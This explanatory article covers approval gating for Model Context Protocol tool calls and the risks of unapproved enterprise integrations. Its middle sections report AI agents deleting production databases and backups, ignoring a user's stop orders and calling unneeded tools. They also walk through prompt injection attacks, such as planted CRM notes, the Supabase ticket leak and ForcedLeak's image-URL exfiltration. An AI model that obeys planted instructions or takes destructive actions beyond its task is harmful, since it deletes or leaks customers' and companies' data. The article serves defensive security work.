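# Approval gating for remote tool calls by language models, and the risks of unapproved enterprise integrations

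## How a model's tool call reaches company systems, and where it can be stopped

A large language model produces text and cannot by itself open a customer's record or send an email. Instead, it writes a structured request, called a tool call, that names a function and gives its arguments, and the application around the model runs that function. Companies now use tool calls to let models read and change records in customer databases, mail systems and ticketing software.

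An approval gate is a step that holds a tool call until someone or something outside the model allows or denies it. Often a person sees the function and its arguments and clicks a button, but the gate can also be a fixed rule or a second model. A call that passes through no gate is an unapproved call. An unapproved integration is a connection to company systems that the organisation has not reviewed or permitted, such as one that an employee sets up between an AI product and a work mailbox without telling anyone. Either can occur without the other, since a connection vetted by the security team may carry thousands of unapproved calls, and an employee's private connection may require approval for every call.

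Many of these connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets AI applications discover and call tools on separate servers. Its main software development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the release post for the standard's July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its tool calls. Inside the host, a separate component called a client handles traffic with each server. A remote MCP server is one that the host reaches over a network. Some AI products also come with connectors, which are ready-made links to particular services, such as a mail system. For a developer, these work much as remote servers do.

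### A support assistant with six tools

The example used from here on is invented. A company gives its support staff an assistant with access to three systems: the customer relationship management (CRM) system, which records customers and the company's dealings with them; an order database; and outgoing mail. Each system has its own server, and the servers offer six tools in total.

| Tool | System | Effect of a call |
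|---|---|---|
| search_contacts | CRM | Returns the customers that match a search term |
| get_contact | CRM | Returns one customer's full record |
| update_contact | CRM | Overwrites fields in a record |
| delete_contact | CRM | Removes a record |
| run_query | Orders database | Runs a database query that the model writes |
| send_email | Mail | Sends a message to any address from the company's account |

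The run_query tool can only look things up if its database account is read-only, but it can change or delete orders if the account has broader permissions.

Suppose an employee tells the assistant that Dana Ruiz has a new phone number and asks it to correct her record and send her a confirmation.

### The path of one call

Before the model can call a tool, the host has to find out what each server offers by sending it a `tools/list` request. The server replies with a definition of each tool, which includes its name, a plain-language description, and a schema for its arguments. The host puts these definitions into the model's context, which is the text the model works from.

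A definition may also include tool annotations, which are labels the server attaches to its own tool. The four main labels, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog post on annotations describes as hints, indicate whether the tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. If the server omits a label, the host is meant to assume the worse answer. A host can use the labels to decide when to ask for confirmation, but a server can label a tool "read-only" even if it deletes files.

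The list is also the earliest place to stop a call. If the host never loads delete_contact, nobody has to catch a bad deletion later. OpenAI's Responses API, which does part of the host's job for developers who build on OpenAI's models, has an allowed_tools setting that imports only a chosen subset of tools. The server can also narrow the list by returning only the tools that the caller's permissions cover. Both lists can change, since the standard lets a server change its tools and notify subscribed hosts.

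Next the model chooses. No programmer wrote down that a change of phone number means a search followed by an update; the model works that out from the employee's request and the tool descriptions. It calls search_contacts, receives two customers named Dana Ruiz, settles on one, and writes a name and arguments for the next call. The client wraps them in a message like this (leaving out some housekeeping fields):

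```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "update_contact",
    "arguments": { "contact_id": "C-2093", "phone": "555-0142" }
  }
}
```

At this point nothing in the CRM has changed, because the model cannot contact the server directly and the host has not yet sent the call. An approval gate normally sits between the model writing a call and the host forwarding it. A reviewer can then inspect the tool and its exact arguments, and a denial causes only a delay. It also keeps the arguments inside the host, which matters when they contain customer data and an outside company runs the server.

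Another reason to put the gate in the host is that, under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the full conversation stays there and each server receives only the information it needs. The CRM server receives a well-formed request about contact C-2093 but cannot check whether the employee asked for this change, or for any change. The design therefore makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and security policies.

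If the host forwards the call, it may still pass through a gateway, a relay that the company runs between its AI applications and the servers. The July 2026 revision made this easier by making each request stand alone and putting the method and tool name in the HTTP headers, the short labelled lines that precede a web request's contents. A gateway can refuse every delete_contact call by name without opening the message, whichever host sent it. But it cannot use those headers to tell an update to the right Dana Ruiz from an update to the wrong one, because the tool name is the same. A server's developer can also mark individual arguments to be copied into headers, though the standard advises against this for passwords, tokens and personal data, because every relay along the way could then read them. To check arguments that are not in the headers, a gateway must read the message body.

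To carry out the call, the server then needs an access token, a string that proves the caller has permission to use an account. Tokens usually come from OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person give one application access to an account in another without sharing a password. Each token has a scope, the set of permissions it grants, such as read-only access to calendars. With the Responses API, the developer must include the token in every request because OpenAI does not store it. If the token's scope leaves out deletion and the server enforces scopes properly, a delete_contact call fails at this stage even if someone approved it earlier.

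A server can also pause during a call to ask the user a question, a feature known in MCP as elicitation. The server replies that it needs more input, the host shows the user the question, and the client repeats the call with the answer attached. In the July release post, Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, gives the example of asking the user to confirm before running a query that would delete data. This safeguard works only if the server's developer has built in the question and the host supports showing it. It also comes later than a gate in the host, because the server has already received the arguments.

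Finally, the result comes back and the host adds it to the model's context. The phone number has already changed, so it is too late to deny the call, but before adding the result the host can still inspect it and keep it from the model. The standard recommends that clients validate results before passing them on. This matters because the model may make another call based on the result, in this case send_email. With OpenAI's API, a single developer request can produce several tool calls in a row.

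Text in a result can influence those later calls. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. This works because models cannot reliably tell those instructions from the user's. In an OpenAI example similar to the one here, a web page contains instructions for the model to look up a customer in the CRM and put the customer's email address into a URL. Fetching the URL discloses the address, even though the CRM tool can only read. MCP isolates the servers from one another, but the model reads output from all of them and can copy text from one into a call to another.

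### Three decisions that share the name "approval"

Product documents and security policies use "approval", "consent" and "authorisation" for at least three decisions, which different people take at different times.

The organisation permits the integration when someone in IT or security approves the assistant's connection to the company's CRM through a particular vendor's server. They typically decide once, before anyone has used the connection, based on what the server is and who runs it.

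The user approves a token's scopes. For example, an employee signs in to the CRM and agrees on a consent screen that the assistant may read and write contacts. That approval covers whatever the assistant does with the token until the token expires or someone revokes it.

In per-call approval, a person sees the arguments of each tool call and decides separately whether to allow it. For example, they might approve or reject changing the phone number on C-2093 to 555-0142.

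In the example, suppose the security team reviewed the CRM server in March and found nothing wrong. In April the employee accepted a consent screen for reading and writing contacts, a permission that in this CRM covers both update_contact and delete_contact. In October the assistant confuses the two customers named Dana Ruiz and, while removing what it takes to be a duplicate, writes a delete_contact call for the wrong one. The integration is permitted, and the token is valid and its scope includes deletion. Both earlier decisions were reasonable, but neither was about this record, which may not have existed in April. The server deletes the customer's record unless the host holds the call and someone reviews it.

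Scopes can also grant more access than the tools can use. OpenAI's list for its Gmail connector contains only read tools, which search for messages, fetch them, or return the user's profile. But the tools that search or fetch mail all require the gmail.modify scope, whose name indicates that it allows more than reading. The consent screen an employee sees is therefore a poor guide to which calls will follow.

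Companies can also take the first two decisions together. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an extension to MCP, lets an organisation use its identity provider (the system behind its staff's single sign-on) to decide which MCP servers each employee can reach. Employees then reach all their connected servers through one login. When announcing that the extension was stable, Model Context Protocol described repeated consent prompts as one of the biggest complaints in enterprise environments. The extension's documentation, also from Model Context Protocol, adds that when each employee authorises servers independently, the security team cannot apply one consistent policy, and the company has to revoke access service by service when somebody leaves. Central authorisation gives the company real control over integrations, but the prompts it removes are the ones about connecting. A separate setting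 in the host determines whether anyone sees the delete_contact call, and the company still has to look for that setting.

Per-call approval does not make up for a company's failure to vet the integration itself. An employee can carefully approve every call and still send customer records to a server whose operator the company knows nothing about.

When a vendor says its product "requires user approval", it helps to know which decision the vendor means. According to OpenAI's documentation, its API by default requests approval before sharing data with a remote server. Each approval covers one tool call, and the developer can use the require_approval parameter to turn the step off for some or all tools. But the request goes to the developer's application, and whether a person sees it depends on how the developer built that application.

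### What the MCP specification asks for

The official Model Context Protocol page on tools currently says that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" with the "ability to deny" a call. It also recommends that applications show which tools the model has, indicate when the model uses one, and present confirmation prompts, but the protocol "does not mandate any specific user interaction model". The human-in-the-loop sentence in the July 2026 revision is unchanged from Model Context Protocol (2025), the November 2025 revision. The project has scheduled the next revision for 30 March 2027.

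Like most internet standards, MCP takes the meanings of its capitalized key words from RFC 2119 and RFC 8174. MUST marks an absolute requirement, while SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for a valid reason, after understanding and weighing the consequences. A developer who considers an approval gate but ships a host without one, preferring another safeguard, can therefore still claim to follow the standard.

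Even if the sentence were a firm rule, it would not clearly require a host to ask before running a call. A host that runs each call immediately and shows a small stop button could argue that it provides an "ability to deny". The recommendation about confirmation prompts is closer to an approval gate, but the page applies it to "operations" in one place and "sensitive operations" in another, without defining which operations are sensitive. With the example's tools, one developer might ask for confirmation on all six and another only on delete_contact.

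The strictest requirements on the page apply to servers, which MUST validate inputs, implement access controls, limit the rate of calls and sanitise outputs. Hosts, through their clients, SHOULD ask for confirmation on sensitive operations, show the user a call's arguments before sending it, and keep a log. One of the few absolute requirements for hosts is that their clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

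The overview page of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification includes the principle that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". That "must" is in lower case, and the same page states that the key words have their defined meaning only in capitals. The sentence therefore reads as a statement of what the project's maintainers want, and a buyer would struggle to hold a vendor to it as a condition of conformance. The page also acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. This is because a tools/call message looks the same to the server whether or not a person reviewed it. The label "supports MCP" therefore doesn't show whether a product has an approval gate, which depends on the host and how its operator has set it up.

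## What can go wrong when tool calls run without review

Without an approval gate, the host forwards each tool call as soon as the model writes it, so a mistake in the call can change the company's systems or disclose its data. In the support assistant, this can go wrong in four ways. An outsider can plant text that steers the model. The model can look up private data and then pass it to someone who should not have it. A server's operator can misuse whatever the host sends. Even without an attacker, the model can misread a request or do more than the employee wanted. Per-call approval helps a lot with some of these risks and very little with others.

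### Planted text that steers the model

Suppose the company's website has a contact form that saves visitors' comments to a notes field in the CRM. A visitor with no account on any of the company's systems enters a made-up name and, in the comments, an instruction to delete another customer's record. Days later, an employee asks the assistant to summarise the new enquiries. The assistant calls search_contacts and get_contact, the CRM server returns the notes with the rest of the record, and the host adds them to the model's context. If the model treats the visitor's text as an instruction, its next call is delete_contact.

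In *When Neither Side Confirms*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a small version of this attack many times. They built an MCP server that held a few notes in memory, with one tool to list the notes and another to delete one. The user asked an agent, a model that chooses and makes its own tool calls, to list the notes and delete one titled "old draft". The returned list contained a planted instruction to also delete a second note, about tax records. The researchers used four versions of this instruction: a message from the account's owner, a routine housekeeping rule, an error report, and one that used the wording of an existing injection benchmark.

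The experiment used five low-cost models and four agent toolkits, the software libraries that developers use to build hosts, with the toolkits' approval settings left at their defaults. In one version of the server, the delete tool's only protection was a "destructive" annotation. In the other, the server rejected any delete call that did not include the argument `confirm=true`. Half the runs on this second version used planted text that mentioned the argument, and half used text that did not. This made three conditions, with 80 runs per model in each.

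| Model | Runs with an attempted deletion, annotation only (of 80) | Runs in which the second note was gone, all conditions (of 240) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 80 | 215 |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 49 | 153 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 43 | 101 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 8 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 | 0 |

Four of the models deleted the second note in 479 of their 960 runs, and the fifth never did. On the server with only an annotation, all 180 attempts succeeded, so the outcome there depended entirely on whether the model attempted the deletion. The choice of toolkit mattered much less than the choice of model. The four models carried out the planted deletion in 105 to 126 of their 240 runs on each toolkit.

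The `confirm=true` argument gave little protection and did not work as an approval gate, because a model could supply it without any person confirming the deletion. The argument is named in both the tool's schema and the server's refusal message. Attempts succeeded in 172 of 175 cases when the planted text mentioned the argument, and still succeeded in 127 of 169 when it did not. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash never touched the tax records, but when it deleted the note the user had asked about, it supplied the confirmation on its first call in 135 of 160 runs.

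These figures are a poor guide to how often a company's assistant would follow planted instructions, because the tests used cheap models and a toy server. DeepSeek never followed the planted instructions, which is encouraging, but the tests covered only four wordings, and a real attacker can keep trying others.

A per-call prompt would have shown a request to delete a note about tax records when the user had asked to delete an old draft, and anyone who read it could have spotted the mismatch. In a separate test with an ordinary deletion request, Yao and colleagues found that two hosts, Crush and Codex CLI, showed an approval dialog before the call reached the server, and that cancelling the dialog stopped the call. The mismatch would be just as clear in the support assistant's prompt, since a delete_contact call makes no sense in the middle of a summary. Per-call approval works best in cases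 like these, as long as the employee reads the prompt before clicking.

### How a read-only lookup leaks data

A tool call can cause harm without deleting or changing anything. In OpenAI's example, a web page gets the model to put a customer's email address into a URL. A URL can carry extra text after the name of the page, and the web server typically records that text in a log. An attacker who runs the server only has to read the log to get the address.

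The fetch only downloads a page, so it looks as harmless as the lookup. A company that gates only destructive tools, meaning those that can do something hard to undo, may therefore let both calls through. If it requires approval for both, the prompt for the lookup will look routine, and only the prompt for the fetch will show a customer's email address inside a URL. An attacker can also encode the address to look like the long strings of letters and digits in many ordinary URLs.

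The support assistant can leak data even though it has no tool for fetching web pages, because send_email can send to any address. Text planted in a notes field could cause the model to look up a customer and email the record to the attacker.

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three conditions that together make such leaks possible: the agent has access to private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, explains that models confuse an attacker's instructions with the user's because both arrive in one sequence of text.

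| Tool | Brings in private data | Brings in outsiders' text | Can send data to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| search_contacts | Yes | Yes, if results include fields that customers fill in | No |
| get_contact | Yes | Yes | No |
| update_contact | No | No | Only if an outsider can see the changed field |
| delete_contact | No | No | No |
| run_query | Yes | Yes, if orders include customers' comments | Only if it can write somewhere an outsider can look |
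| send_email | No | No | Yes |

Even with honest server operators, as the table assumes, get_contact supplies two of the three parts and send_email supplies the third. A security team that reviewed the CRM and mail servers separately could have found nothing wrong with either. Willison criticizes MCP for encouraging users to combine tools from different sources in this way. A single server can also supply all three parts. He points to GitHub's MCP server, which could read public issues that anyone can file, read private code repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that would expose what it had read.

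Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated leaks of this kind, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave. A company can do the same, which is often easier than keeping hostile text out of a customer database, but this only addresses leaks. The planted deletion requires neither private data nor an outbound channel, so the company could remove send_email and still lose customer records.

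### Two leaks that researchers demonstrated

In July 2025 the AI security company General Analysis showed how a support ticket could leak a database. Willison (2025) describes the attack in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*. A developer connects the coding assistant Cursor to a Supabase database through Supabase's MCP server and asks it to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions planted by an attacker. The assistant follows them and copies private data from elsewhere in the database into a text field that the attacker can see. The Supabase server alone supplied all three parts of the combination: access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send the data out.

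The database's row-level security rules, which limit the rows each account may see, made no difference because the assistant used service_role, an account exempt from them. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) objects that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but agrees that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privileges. Supabase also stated that no customer had reported a data leak through MCP.

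An approval prompt before each call could have stopped this attack at two points. The developer had asked for a list of tickets, so a query on the tickets table was expected. The next query read data unrelated to that request, and the one after it wrote the data into a ticket. A developer who could read database queries would have had good reason to refuse either of those last two. Supabase noted that most MCP clients, including Cursor and Claude Code, ask for approval of each call, and it recommended leaving that setting on. It also warned that users get tired of prompts and that an attacker may push the suspicious part of a call off the screen.

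Supabase had already wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow instructions inside them, and had experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. Both defences reduced the risk but did not remove it. Its read-only mode would have blocked the write into the ticket, but Supabase still ranked prompt injection as the main concern in that mode, because the model can read private data and reveal it some other way. Its main advice was to keep agents away from production data, the live data a business runs on.

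The second demonstration targeted Agentforce, the AI agent product of the CRM company Salesforce. The security company Noma found a flaw in it and named the flaw ForcedLeak. Martin (2025), in *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed*, retraces the attack with quotations from Noma. Salesforce customers can put a form on their website that turns a visitor's details into a sales lead in the CRM. Noma planted instructions in the form's description field, which holds up to 42,000 characters according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. When an employee later asked Agentforce an ordinary question about the lead, it followed the planted instructions as well as the employee's, queried the CRM for sensitive lead information, and put that information into the address of an image.

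When software displays an answer containing an image, it requests the image from the server named in the image's address and sends the data along with that request. Salesforce guarded against this with a list of domains from which its pages could load content, but the registration of one listed domain had lapsed. Willison recounts that the researchers registered that domain and watched the lead data arrive in their server's logs.

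Noma reported the flaw to Salesforce on 28 July 2025 and announced it on 25 September. On 8 September, Salesforce began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for Agentforce's output. It also took back the expired domain.

A per-call approval prompt probably would not have helped much. The employee, who was asking about a lead, would have seen a CRM query and had to notice that it covered more data than the question required. The data left through an image in the answer, and loading an image is not a tool call, so an approval gate could not have stopped that step. Salesforce's fix was to prevent Agentforce from sending output to untrusted URLs. A company that builds its own host needs a similar control over links and images, however it handles tool calls. OpenAI also warns developers about embedding image URLs that come from tool results.

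### Servers that keep what they receive

Unlike the attackers described so far, the operator of a remote MCP server doesn't need to plant text, because the server already handles the data in the assistant's tool calls. Suppose the company connects its assistant to the CRM through a server run by a small outside firm, because the CRM's vendor doesn't offer one. When the assistant corrects Dana Ruiz's phone number, the firm receives her contact ID and new number. When the assistant calls get_contact, her whole record passes through the firm's machines on the way back to the assistant. If the firm keeps copies, nothing in the conversation will look unusual.

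A dishonest operator can also request more data than the job needs, since operators write the tool definitions for their own servers. The firm could add an argument called "reason" to update_contact and describe it as a summary of the conversation so far. The model would fill it in, perhaps with order details from a different server. OpenAI says its API asks for approval by default because a server might request data that a developer would not want to share. It also warns that a malicious server can include hidden instructions for the model and that a tool's behavior may change without notice.

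If a request to change a phone number also included a summary of the whole conversation, a per-call prompt would show the extra argument, and the employee could refuse the call. But if the arguments are only the ID and the number, the prompt looks the same whether or not the operator is honest. Approving a call also doesn't control what it returns. The result of a get_contact call contains everything the company knows about the customer, even though the call itself contains only an ID.

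The firm also needs its own access to the CRM to pass requests along. The firm, or anyone who stole its tokens, could use that access at any time to download every contact, without the model making a tool call. An approval gate in the host cannot stop these requests because they never pass through the host. The only approval that applies to this risk is the organisation's decision to permit the integration.

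### Doing more than the user asked

An employee asks the assistant whether Dana Ruiz's latest order has shipped. One call to run_query would answer the question, but the assistant also opens her full CRM record and looks through her past orders in case they are useful. The answer is correct and no one has attacked the system, but the model's context now contains private data that the task did not require. An attacker who later plants an instruction could use that data.

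*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models call more tools than a request needs. The OverAct benchmark has 720 requests in eight areas where privacy matters, such as banking, healthcare and email, and the agent has six tools in each area. The researchers determined the smallest set of tools that would satisfy each request, then divided the number of tools the model called by the number in that set. A ratio of 2 means the model called twice as many tools as it needed.

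All seven models tested made more tool calls than needed, with averages from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. Overall, they made about 0.7 unnecessary calls per request. DeepSeek-v3's low average is less impressive than it looks because it also missed more of the necessary tools than any other model. About half of the unnecessary calls were exploratory, meaning the model gathered more information closely related to the request.

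The wording of the user's request had the largest effect on unnecessary tool use. Zhang and colleagues wrote precise, moderate and vague versions of each request, all needing exactly the same tools. With precise wording, the models called almost no unnecessary tools, and with vague wording they called 2.7 times as many tools. Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, made no measurable difference. Unnecessary tool use increased with the number of available tools up to about 24, then levelled off.

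Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that compares the losses from two errors. Suppose the model puts the probability that a tool is needed at p. If M is the loss from missing a necessary tool and U is the loss from an unnecessary call, then leaving the tool out has an expected loss of p × M, and calling it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × U. The model does best to call the tool whenever p is greater than U / (U + M). If missing a necessary tool is four times as bad as an unnecessary call, the threshold is 0.2, so the model should call some tools that it thinks are probably not needed. A vague request makes more tools look possibly relevant, so more of them exceed the threshold. The researchers offer this as a way to make sense of the results and do not claim that models actually perform the calculation.

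The benchmark defines necessary calls strictly by the literal words of the request, but a user might welcome some of the extra lookups. The researchers therefore asked people to judge 340 of them. The judges called 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. The unwanted share was 64% for vague requests and 93% for precise ones, although the figure for precise requests is based on only 30 calls.

Giving models a list of permitted tools worked well only when the list was exact. If it included a few extra tools, the models used them roughly in proportion to their number. Asking models to justify each planned call increased excess calls, from a ratio of 2.28 to 2.42 in a test on moderate and vague requests. When the models then removed the calls they could not justify, the ratio fell to 1.68, but they also dropped some calls they needed.

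Per-call approval could catch these unnecessary lookups, since the employee knows what they asked for and the prompt shows what the model is about to look up. But at the benchmark's average rate, unnecessary lookups would add about seven prompts to every ten requests, on top of the prompts for calls that employees need. Each of these lookups would seem harmless, so an employee in a hurry would have little reason to refuse it.

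### Deletions that nobody wanted

A model that goes beyond its task can do far more damage when it has a destructive tool. In 2026 PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses, lost its production database this way. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that Cursor's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the database and its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. According to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”*, the agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It used a token it had found, and PocketOS had not realised the token allowed deletions.

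The disruption lasted more than 30 hours, but PocketOS eventually recovered the data, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. The Verge advises some caution about the details because part of the story comes from the agent's own account, and a model's explanation of its actions can be wrong.

A prompt before that request would have shown an attempt to delete a storage volume during a job about credentials, and a developer who read it would probably have said no. The prompt might not have shown that the volume held live customer data, or that deleting it would also delete the backups. The gate would also have had to cover the route the agent took. An agent that can run commands can send a request straight to a provider with any token it finds, and a gate on the provider's connector does not intercept that request.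 The deletion would have failed by any route if the token had lacked permission to delete volumes.

Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, a Russian-language news report from July, describes another case, in which Claude Opus 5 destroyed a live database after apparently mistaking it for a test one. Backups saved only part of the data. The developer could have caught the mistake at once if an approval prompt had named the live database. With a prompt that showed only the command, the developer might also have assumed it would run on a test database and approved it.

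Tool calls need approval even when the user can interrupt the agent. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta, gave an assistant called OpenClaw access to her Gmail account after it had worked properly on a test account. According to 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия*, OpenClaw began deleting and archiving hundreds of messages and continued despite her orders to stop. An approval gate would have held the first deletion until she answered, and a prompt showing which message OpenClaw was about to delete would have given her enough information to refuse.

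Approval prompts are much less useful when the harm is hidden inside a program. In autumn 2026 a developer reported that the coding agent Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files in 103 seconds. He had told it to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* explains that the agent was clearing out an old test folder containing 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. The cleanup script the agent had written protected linked folders at the top level but missed those nested further down, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The deletions also destroyed the file history he could have used to recover his work.

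The only source for this case is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. If the post is accurate, an approval prompt would have shown him a request to run a cleanup script on an old test folder, and he would very likely have agreed, since that was part of the job he had assigned. He would have seen the problem only if he had read the script and known how the nested links worked. The same difficulty could arise with run_query in the support assistant, if its database account can make changes. An employee can judge a request to delete contact C-2093, but few support staff could tell from thirty lines of database code which orders it would remove.

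It can also be hard to establish afterwards whether an agent was responsible. In October 2026 the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an AI agent had erased the finished edit of an entire season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*, shortly after the production company had given it access to a server. According to Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent*, the broadcaster, TV4, blamed human factors and a failed backup system but did not entirely rule out AI. The raw footage survived, but the season, due to air on 22 November, has been postponed to 2027. Nobody can tell whether an approval prompt would have prevented the loss until it is known which command deleted the files and who or what issued it.

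## Deciding which integrations to allow

Anyone who holds the access token or other credential for a connection can use that connection without going through the approval gate. A company therefore has to decide which connections should exist before it decides which calls need approval.

### How unapproved integrations arise

Suppose a support employee finds an AI tool that drafts replies to customers. They sign up with their work email address, and a consent screen asks for access to their work mailbox. They click "Allow" without involving anyone in IT, and the tool's maker receives an access token for the mailbox. It often also receives a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the employee again.

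A developer might create an unapproved integration by starting a small MCP server on a laptop to connect a coding assistant to the orders database, and pasting a database key into its configuration file. Snowflake's *The Enterprise Guide to MCP Gateways* (2026) explains that such a connection works immediately and keeps whatever access it had at setup, and that companies rarely review that access. Sometimes staff share keys because the product gives them no better option. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, Supabase's head of security, Bil Harmer, says that people who wanted to use Supabase through Claude previously had to own the organisation's account or receive a personal access token.

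The security team doesn't know which of these tokens and keys exist, so it can't revoke them when an employee leaves or a tool's developer reports a breach. It also doesn't know what they give access to. The consent screen may have covered one calendar or every file in the employee's account, and the database key may belong to an account that can delete orders. The team doesn't know where the data ends up either. Customer records could be in the developer's logs in another country, under terms that only the employee has accepted.

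It is hard to say how common this is. Snowflake cites steep growth in MCP traffic, including a 22-fold rise in tool calls at the monitoring company Datadog since the last quarter of 2025 and a 400% rise in a single quarter at the workplace software company Atlassian. But those figures include calls over both permitted and unpermitted connections. Snowflake also claims, without a number or source, that this traffic is entirely ungoverned in most organisations, and it published the guide on its own blog to make the case for gateways. A company will learn more from listing its own connections than from these figures.

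### Three incidents that approval prompts could not have stopped

Drift is an AI chat agent owned by the sales software company Salesloft. It held OAuth tokens for customers who had connected it to their Salesforce CRM. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, which summarises an investigation by the security firm Mandiant, an intruder got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the customers' tokens.

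*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief queried customers' Salesforce systems directly between 8 and 18 August. The thief first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases, then exported records in bulk. One query was for up to 10,000 support cases. The thief then searched the exports for passwords and cloud access keys that might open other systems.

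Google told The Hacker News (2025) that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations. One of them was the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, which searched the data stolen from it and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens. It saw no suspicious use of them but replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August. Eight days later, Google's investigators confirmed that the thief had also used tokens from Drift's email integration to get into very few Google Workspace accounts.

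No model wrote those queries and no host forwarded them, so a customer that had required approval for everything Drift's chat agent did would have lost the same records. Salesforce offered Drift in its own app marketplace until the theft, so employees did not have to bring it in secretly.

The 2026 attack on the hosting company Vercel started with an unapproved integration. Context.ai, a small AI company, had released AI Office Suite, which let AI agents act in a user's other applications. Context.ai stated in its *Security Update* (2026) that at least one Vercel employee had apparently signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. In March 2026, Context.ai detected an intruder in its cloud environment. It later concluded that the intruder had probably taken some users' OAuth tokens, and that one of these had been used to access Vercel's Google Workspace.

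According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google Workspace account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and then reached internal systems. There, the attacker read some customers' environment variables, which are settings stored alongside an application and often include passwords and keys. The customers had not marked these variables as "sensitive", a setting that prevents anyone from reading the values back. Vercel told the affected customers to replace their credentials and closed the incident on 16 October.

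Context.ai and Vercel agree on the attacker's route but emphasise different things. Context.ai points out that Vercel was never its customer and that Vercel's own settings seem to have let an employee grant such broad access. Vercel's bulletin describes Context.ai as a third-party tool that an employee used, and does not discuss the permissions. Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* attributes the breach to a "definition gap" rather than a procurement gap. Vercel had bought nothing from Context.ai, so a review of its suppliers would probably have missed the connection. An approval prompt could have protected the employee from a mistake by Context.ai's agents, but the attacker had the token and didn't need to go through the agents.

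Asana, which makes project management software, had an incident that involved no attacker. It launched its own MCP server on 1 May 2025, and on 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one customer's data to MCP users at another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the data included task details, comments and uploaded files, and that Asana estimated the bug affected about 1,000 customers. UpGuard (2025), quoting Asana's notice to customers, reported no indication that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another company's data. Asana sent that notice on 16 June, twelve days after finding the bug. According to SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025), Asana also reset every connection to the server, so customers had to reconnect manually.

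Suppose an employee at one company had asked a model to list overdue tasks during those five weeks. An approval prompt would have shown an ordinary search with sensible arguments, because the fault was in what the server might return. If the server returned another company's tasks, that company would have seen no prompt, because the call came from the first company's host.

### Start with the connections that already exist

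The first step is to list existing connections, partly because some controls affect only new ones. For example, a Claude setting that stops staff from linking work accounts to personal Claude accounts leaves earlier links in place.

The list has to draw on several sources. Administrators of the company's work accounts can check which outside applications have access to them. After its breach, Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's Google application so that other companies' administrators could look for it. The CRM and other business systems have their own records of connected applications. A server on a developer's laptop may appear in neither place, so someone also has to search computers and code for MCP configuration files and stored keys. Larsen and colleagues recommend that companies affected by the Drift theft use Trufflehog, a program that scans for passwords and keys. It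 would also suit this search.

For each connection, the company needs to know who set it up, who holds the credential, what it allows, and whether anyone still uses it. Even a careful list can miss a company involved in a connection. Context.ai's agents, for example, reached users' other applications through another outside service, which a list naming Context.ai could omit.

It also helps to check what systems contain before connecting them. A legal commentary on Mondaq recommends first identifying personal information, partners' data and other confidential material. Such a search can turn up secrets like Cloudflare's 104 API tokens, which few people would expect to be stored in a CRM.

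### Check who runs the server

The next question is whether the service's own provider or an intermediary runs the server. OpenAI advises developers to choose the official server where one exists, such as the one the payments company Stripe hosts for its own service. It warns them to take extra care with "aggregators", which pass requests on to a service that someone else runs. The small outside firm in the earlier CRM example is an aggregator.

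If the CRM's vendor offers no server, the company could run one itself. OpenAI's Secure MCP Tunnel lets supported OpenAI products connect to a private server without exposing it to the public internet. Running its own server removes the outside firm, but the results still go to OpenAI when the host adds them to the model's context.

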